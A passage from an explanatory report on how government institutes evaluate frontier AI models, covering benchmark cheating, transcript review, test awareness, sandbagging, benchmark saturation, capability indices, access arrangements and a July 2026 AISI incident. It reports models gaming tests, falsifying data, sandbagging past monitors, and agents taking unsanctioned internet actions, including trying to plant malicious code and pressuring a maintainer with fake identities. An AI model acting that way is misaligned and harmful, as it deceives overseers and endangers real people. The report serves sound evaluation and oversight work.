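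The better remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. If there is no time for that, testers should at least publish two scores, one counting cheating as success and the other counting it as failure. The cheating hardly matters if the two scores are close, but a gap as large as METR's means the test hasn't measured the ability.

### How much cheating varies between models

Some newer models cheat far less. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private testing for AI developers, launched a self-funded public tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated much more, at 50.9% and 62.8%,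 according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks, so an institute should measure cheating on its own tasks instead of relying on a published rate. Published rates are still useful for deciding which models' transcripts need the most attention. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%. The next model's rate was 39%.

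### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. AISI reviewed 6,390 runs in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model refused the task in about 30% of its runs. It kept entering apologies in the tool for submitting answers, and the scoring software recorded these runs as ordinary failures.

AISI's staff first read a sample of failed runs from each model, then counted messages and tool calls across all the runs. They also searched for telltale phrases and had a language model look for particular behaviours in a smaller set of runs. The counts alone revealed the refusals, because those runs were unusually long and the model being tested had used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

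Ten checks by the language model on 90 failed runs cost about £300, so the same checks on all 6,390 runs would have cost up to about £21,000. It makes sense to do the cheap counts on every run and save the more expensive language model checks for runs that look odd or would change the conclusion.

A review can show that a run is invalid, but not what the model would have done in a valid one. The refusing model might have solved many more tasks or hardly any more, and testers have to fix the fault and run the test again to find out. AISI also recommends publishing the results of these checks with the scores, so that readers don't have to take the data's quality on trust.

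### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which is which. They often report the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

A 2025 study of nine models found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with 746 newer transcripts and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so the drop in the top value from 0.95 to 0.89 doesn't mean that models have got worse at telling tests from real conversations. The results also depend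 on the source of the real conversations, since every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more lifelike than the rest.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly. The main evidence on whether they think about being tested without being asked comes from their written reasoning. In 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting the rate was 50.6%.

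Mentions of being tested were far less frequent in GPT-5.6 Sol's output than in GPT-5.5's, but that isn't necessarily good news. As Transformer points out, GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without writing that down.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this distorts tests of ability less than tests of tendency. A success still shows ability, whatever the model believed about the situation, so an ability score is misleading only if the model also cheats or holds back. A test of tendency measures what the model chooses to do, which may depend on whether it thinks the consequences are real.

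In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about how well behaved the model is, because Apollo had only three days for its tests and Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the rules more clearly ruled out using the internet. It often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. However,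 in earlier real incidents, models from other developers broke the rules after wrongly deciding that their surroundings were simulated.

More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original records. It seriously breached what users would accept 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap remained in the tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, so awareness is less likely to explain the improvement, though the models may have been aware without saying so. To use this method, an institute would need the developer's records of real use.

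### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. It is the main way a model's awareness of being tested could make the result of an ability test unreliable, and it would be most dangerous in tests that decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

Attempts to detect sandbagging have had limited success. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform, it did so without setting off monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to, but not that it does so on its own. Still, if monitors miss sandbagging that researchers have ordered, the lack of an alert in an ordinary test is weak evidence that none took place.

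Sandbagging is harder to catch than cheating because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. A model's written reasoning may reveal the difference, but OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Li and colleagues describe several studies that found signals of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and in some of them, altering those signals changed how the model behaved. Outside testers usually can't run such studies on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the models' internals.

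Institutes can still look for patterns that a lack of ability wouldn't explain. A model deserves a closer look if it writes excellent software but fails easy hacking tasks, or if it scores much lower than its predecessor on a single dangerous subject. This check would miss a model that held back by a similar amount on every test.

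## Noticing when a benchmark no longer separates models, and replacing it

A test stops being useful when every leading model gets nearly the same score on it, even if the test is sound and free of cheating. Testers then need to know why the scores have bunched together, what to replace the test with, and how to compare the new results with the old.

### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. The ceiling can be well below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified, where it was about 84% because the remaining tasks were faulty. Models that all outscore people can still differ from one another, so reaching the human score doesn't mean a benchmark is saturated.

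*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses "stagnation" for scores that bunch together below the ceiling. On LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, the top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other, at around 79%. A stagnant test may separate models again after a technical advance, so retiring it could be a mistake. Testers often can't tell stagnation from saturation, where scores have reached the ceiling, because they seldom know where the ceiling is. Experts can help by examining the tasks that every top model fails. If most of those tasks are faulty, the test is probably saturated, but if most are sound, models still have room to improve.

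Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, suggest a way to check. They gave nine open models 100 examples from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, sample answers, settings or stray characters. The models scored 95% to 97% at classifying film reviews by sentiment. They gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with 33% to 54% if errors at the same rate had been random. The models were much less consistent on harder datasets.

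Consistency can also separate models with similar scores. On a reading test, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Rewording the questions can therefore get more information from a saturated test with little effort. High consistency doesn't prove mastery, because a model can be consistently wrong, and the questions may cover only part of the ability.

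### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, as fractions, and m is the number of questions the formula counts. R is the gap between the two models in standard errors. An index of at least 0.9 is "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 is "high", 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 is "low", and anything less is "very low".

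By default, m is the square root of the actual number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever look saturated if m were the full count.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on 1,000 questions:

| Questions counted (m) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors (R) | Index | Label |
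|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 32 (the default) | 7.5 points | 0.53 | 0.75 | High |
| 1,000 (the full count) | 1.3 points | 2.99 | 0.0001 | Very low |

When all 1,000 questions are counted, the four-point gap is three standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference. But the default treats the questions as if there were only 32, which puts the same gap well within the noise.

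Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices affect their results. Switching from the default to the full count left the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. Counting one question per benchmark gave a correlation of 0.88, and 23.3% kept their label. Comparing the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks by how saturated they are, but not for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

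Using the full count doesn't make the labels reliable either. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems. The default index is 0.92. With the full count it falls to 0.14, which is labelled "low", even though the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, too small to show that the models differ.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench gets an index value of 0.99 although its top models lose about a fifth of the marks. An institute with its own results would do better to compare the top models task by task and report separately how far they are from the highest possible score.

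### Which benchmarks had saturated

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most from developers' reports and added some to cover neglected types, such as multilingual tests. At the default setting, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. A different setting would change that count. Some of the 29, like LiveBench, are stagnant.

They also tested six hypotheses about why benchmarks saturate:

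| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, with 56 public tests and four private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | More English-only tests had saturated, but they were older, at 49 months on average against 33 |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Partly supported. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, but synthetic tests were too new to judge |
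| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Supported for age, but popularity added little once age was taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

The private tests did no better, but this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help, because there were only four of them. If privacy made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four had saturated, so on a simple count even a perfect record would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance. Developers could also see scores on these tests and compete to raise them, which is less true of a government's unpublished tests. Keeping a test private still guards against contamination, but it can't prevent the test from becoming too easy.

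When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but that trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that models have improved while the questions stayed the same.

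The effect of test size is partly built into the index. The same gap between scores of 92% and 88% gives an index of 0.91 with 100 questions, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.41 with 10,000. Larger tests measure more precisely, but this study can't show how much longer they keep separating models.

### More questions or harder ones

Adding questions helps when a test is too imprecise to show real differences. A tester who treats the scores as independent needs about 430 questions to distinguish 92% from 88%, but about 6,000 to distinguish 92% from 91%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR's time horizons for this imprecision, noting that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Both models were far below the ceiling, so harder tasks would not have helped much. Requiring that intervals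 not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, but more tasks of medium length would have made the comparison clearer.

Near the ceiling, more of the same questions are a poor investment. If the top models all answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 100 can separate them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this with a formula:

usefulness of a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

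Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is a curve that peaks when θ equals c. The last term, z, measures from 0 to 1 how predictable leaks or targeted training have made the question. As c rises, easy questions stop contributing, and the builder has to replace them with questions whose difficulty is close to the new c.

Such questions become harder to find as models approach expert level. Many graduates can write and check an undergraduate problem, but when a model is as good as most specialists, only a few specialists can write a question it gets wrong and be sure of the correct answer. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of each useful question rises at an accelerating rate, but their economic model assumes this acceleration; they did not measure it. Their data on more than 1,000 professionals from the hiring platform micro1 concern the extra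 pay for scarce judgement, which supports rising costs but not the exact shape of the curve.

AI may eventually make tests cheaper to write, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Tasks that are hard to do but easy to check are a better way to keep costs down, though they don't exist for every dangerous ability. Judging a new laboratory protocol, for example, may still require a specialist or an experiment.

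Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test builders will spend too little. Suppose £1 million of new questions would be worth £3 million in total to the people who rely on the scores, but the builder could collect only a fifth of that, £600,000. The builder would lose money by writing them, although society would gain. This is a good argument for public funding, especially for tests of dangerous abilities, which have few paying customers.

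### Hidden pools and regular updates

A builder can make a private test last longer by using only part of it at a time. With 1,000 hidden questions, for example, the builder could use a different 250 in each of four rounds, so that a leak in one round spoils only a quarter of the pool. But each round's standard error is twice that of the full test. The sets may also differ in difficulty, so scores may improve between rounds just because the second set was easier.

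Other builders keep adding new questions. This protects against memorisation, but it doesn't prevent saturation if the new questions are as easy as the old ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that regularly adds questions, had a saturation index of 0.77. Builders also have to keep raising the difficulty, which requires a permanent team and makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* presents a tool for examining benchmarks question by question to see which abilities they measure. An audit like this can help a builder with a limited budget keep the informative questions and drop the rest.

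### Retirement rules set in advance

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide, before releasing a test, when they will revise or retire it. Otherwise an institute could keep or drop a test depending on whether its results are convenient. A simple rule would be to replace the test once two rounds in a row have failed to separate the newest models from their predecessors, or once the best score's margin of error reaches the ceiling.

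Work on a replacement has to start well before the old test stops separating models. If the best score rises by 15 points a year and a new test takes a year to build, an institute that waits until models reach 90% to start will have no useful test for most of the following year. It should start when the best score is around 70%. It should also check the new test for faulty tasks before retiring the old one, since OpenAI had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

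Another warning sign is that results start to depend on how the tester analyses them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this happened as models became too capable for METR's tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models. Testers can check for this by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the differences between models remain.

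A test that no longer separates frontier models may still separate weaker ones. An institute could keep using it to see when small or freely downloadable models reach a level the leading models passed a year earlier.

### Carrying a trend over to a new test

Replacing a test breaks the trend unless the old scores can be compared with the new ones. Running old models on the new test is the most direct way to do this, but those models may no longer be available. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. An institute should therefore run both tests on the same models before switching, while it still has access to them.

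A team replacing a benchmark can carry some old questions over into the new test. These questions should range from easy to hard and stay secret. If they leak, newer models will score too high on them, which makes those models look more capable than they are and the rest of the new test look harder than it is.

Item response theory uses overlaps like these to build a common scale. Educational researchers developed it to compare pupils who had sat different exams. It gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and estimates both together from the results. Nguyen and Fithian used it when they tested METR's assumption about human time.

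The same method works on whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In this example, both tests have a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken |
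| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

Model B took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare them. The tester divides the log-odds of B's score on each test by the slope to find how far B's ability is above or below that test's difficulty. B is ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.1, or 13.9 points, above the old test's difficulty and 8.5 points below the new test's, so the new test is 22.3 points harder. Model A's ability matches the old test's difficulty and Model C's matches the new test's, so C is 22.3 points ahead of A although they never took the same test. The formula predicts that C would score about 90% on the old test.

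Contamination can distort this comparison. If it had raised Model B's old score from 80% to 90%, C would appear to be 30.4 points ahead of A, even though neither model had changed. Using several connecting models makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but contamination that affects them all will still distort it.

The models used to connect the tests should also score in the middle of the range. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7. Two lucky answers near the ceiling can therefore shift the whole scale, so it is best to connect the tests before the old one saturates.

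### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A model gets a higher value for doing well on harder benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it.

Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145. A model has to gain roughly 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but will saturate sooner.

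Epoch AI now estimates the index with a Bayesian method and publishes a 90% range for each model. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. METR's November 2026 update includes a modelling method called MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix, but it is unconfirmed whether MCI is also a combined scale.

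### Where combined scales mislead

A single number can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on science questions like GPQA's, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank the two tests by difficulty for both groups, so the post proposes four scales for different skills. A model with a middling overall score could also be exceptional at virology, so a government worried about biological weapons needs to track the trend in each dangerous ability separately.

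The comparison also depends on how much the tests overlap. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adapted the index for its own use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Even where tests overlap, one laboratory may have used a better scaffold or a larger token budget than another. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists like-for-like scores among the improvements the method still needs.

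Scales that combine several benchmarks can saturate too. Epoch AI includes a model in its scale only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would not qualify until someone tested it on harder ones.

A more basic objection, which Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability*, is that measuring the speed of progress requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and no such scale exists for AI ability. A higher score usually means a better model, but a small rise may be a huge advance or a trivial one. For scientific breakthroughs, Lewis notes, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters more than any later improvement in the success rate.

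This objection applies to a recent estimate based on Anthropic's own index. METR spent from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That ratio is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down, and the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about that assumption. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

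METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the data. A government should be more confident in an apparent acceleration that also shows up in a measure with different units, such as the time or money needed to finish a fixed piece of research.

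## Organising tests inside a government institute

A government institute without legal powers has to agree terms with each developer before it receives a model, much as METR could study Anthropic's research only on terms that Anthropic accepted. It also needs suitable tests, enough time to run them and a safe place to do so.

### Choosing which version of a model to test

An institute that tests a model before release can report a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. But the developer may keep changing the model until launch, so the institute should record which version it tested and repeat a few tests on the released version. The US centre's agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

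Developers often give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can test what the models can do. AISI can switch off a developer's classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. A model may still refuse because it was trained to, so a request for a model without safeguards should cover both the filters and the trained refusals.

The institute should also ask for the model's written reasoning, which can expose cheating or a suspicion of being tested. Products sold to the public may show only a summary of it. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that began in late 2025 and includes shared access to data and work on monitoring models' reasoning.

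Most frontier models run on the developer's computers, so the developer could record an institute's private questions. The institute and the developer should agree in advance whether the developer may keep them. Classified questions need a stricter arrangement, and the US agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

| Institute | Where it sits | How it gets models | Power over releases |
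|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary agreements | None |
| CAISSI | NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission has a legal right to request access | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

AISI is part of a government department (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*), but it isn't a regulator. Several developers cooperate with it under memoranda of understanding with the UK government. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

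The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. One model can go through several evaluations, so the centre may not have tested more models than AISI. The centre had agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before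 they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, is only consulted on setting this up. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, for example to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Act set these enforcement powers to start in August 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also have to show that their own evaluations are valid and reproducible.

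Developers have voluntarily given both institutes access to many models, partly because the testing helps them. In 2025, AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards. But a developer can stop cooperating, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. An institute that depends on goodwill may also be tempted to soften a critical report to get the next model. Legal powers reduce both problems, but an institute still needs staff who can run a good test.

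Congress is considering three bills that would take the United States closer to compulsory testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would help with systems that could do damage before release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

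### Building, commissioning or borrowing tests

The cheapest way for an institute to get a test is to use an existing one. AISI's free software, Inspect, comes with many public benchmarks installed, as does Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Governments, companies and academics all use Inspect, so an institute can compare its results with theirs and notice if its own set-up is faulty. The drawback is that developers can see public benchmarks too.

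An institute can also work with a company that specialises in writing tests. Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, under a joint research agreement with the US centre. The government chose the subject. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and Scale released the benchmark on 28 October 2026.

DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and chemical synthesis. The answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally scored about 50%, while the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

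Scale also found that models were no more likely to refuse when a question carried a high risk and little benefit. This is worrying, because a sensible model would refuse such questions more often. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had harmful uses. That isn't always a mistake, since most people who ask such questions have good reasons.

Scale's researchers also wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. They couldn't determine that from the model's accuracy on questions, as the 2025 biology trial showed.

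An institute that works with a company does not have to hire every kind of specialist, but the company then knows the test questions. Scale builds tests for private customers as well as governments. An agreement with such a company should therefore settle who keeps the questions, who else may use them and who may publish the scores.

An institute has the most control when it builds its own tests, and it may have no alternative when the subject matter is secret. But this can be too expensive for a small institute. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published in La Nación. The $1.9 million biology trial would have taken almost a fifth of the US centre's annual budget, compared with about 2% of AISI's.

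One agency could also maintain private tests for others. In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers really have no access to the data, such a platform could save smaller institutes from having to write their own questions.

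It makes sense for an institute to borrow tests of general abilities and spend its money on private tests of dangerous abilities. France's institute, INESIA, suggests first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

### Keeping questions secret and methods open

When a test is public, other people can find its mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could read the SWE-bench Verified tasks, so they were able to show that many were faulty. But public questions end up in training data, and some questions about weapons or hacking would be dangerous to publish.

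Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing as much as possible in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of its parent department. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- the method;
- the exact model and settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result;
- any conflict of interest.

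Government institutes should withhold dangerous material, details of how they got past safeguards, and questions that would lose their value if models trained on them. The amount of detail can also depend on the reader. The public might see the scores, a description of the test and some invented examples, while trusted governments see more sensitive material and the developer gets a full account of the weaknesses it has to fix.

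Evaluators still disagree about how many questions to keep private. The Canadian post argues for a large share, because developers could use published questions to generate many similar ones for training. Publishing a small share is still useful, because a model scoring much better on those questions than on equally difficult private ones would suggest contamination.

Classified tests are the hardest to check. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while the agencies still make the final decision.

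This is a good way to get a second opinion on a secret test, since these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. However, they work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

The government is also keeping some of the rules secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary framework after a nonprofit sued for them. The government has a strong case for hiding test questions, but a much weaker one for hiding how it chooses models and judges the results.

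### Fitting the work into 30 days

The executive order originally proposed a review period of 90 days, which the final version cut to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An institute might use 30 days like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Set up access and check that the model runs properly |
| 5–11 | Find the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance |
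| 12–19 | Run the full tests |
| 20–26 | Read transcripts, correct faults and repeat the affected tests |
| 27–30 | Write the report and let the developer check it for errors |

This plan is illustrative, and one broken task or a week of poor access would disrupt it. It leaves no time to write questions or recruit volunteers, so the tests have to be ready before the model arrives. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would not have covered the first stage, and no pre-release window under discussion is long enough for a laboratory trial.

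Such trials have to wait until after release, but testers may have time to finish other work before the public release, because the order's 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. If the team has to drop a test, it should say so in its report, since readers may otherwise take the lack of a finding as a good result.

### Who can stop a report

Within a few weeks, the US centre lost its ability to publish. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

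In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. In November, the Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the halt had lasted for months.

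Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time. One director had left in April within days of starting, and his successor resigned after a few months.

The centre needs more attention and money, and some people argue that closer ties to the president could bring both. But it could report to the White House and still publish its findings. While they stay private, outside researchers can't check them and the public can't tell whether the government acted on a worrying result. Scale's release of DualChem in October suggests that an outside partner can still publish, though this doesn't replace the centre's own assessments.

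Developers can also obstruct a report if the access agreement gives them a say over publication. An institute should settle the rules before the first test, when nobody knows whose model will do badly. It could give the developer ten working days to point out factual errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, but no right to change the conclusions. It could also let security officials remove dangerous details, and should mark each removal in the published report.

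### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents attempt hacking challenges. It tested seven models across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

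| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

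The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and within an hour it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Detection took three days because AISI relied on general security monitoring and did not monitor the agents as they worked.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from the test environment. It did so because a real attacker would have access and the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved.

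Faulty instructions were part of the cause. In some runs, they led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

AISI says it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using the internet in this way, because such warnings had not seemed necessary. But OpenAI says, according to Country News, that both of its agent's actions involved internet use that the prompt had forbidden. The two statements may refer to different parts of the instructions or different runs. If a model did ignore an explicit rule, clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough.

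Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The missing safeguards and faulty tasks also made the conditions unusual.

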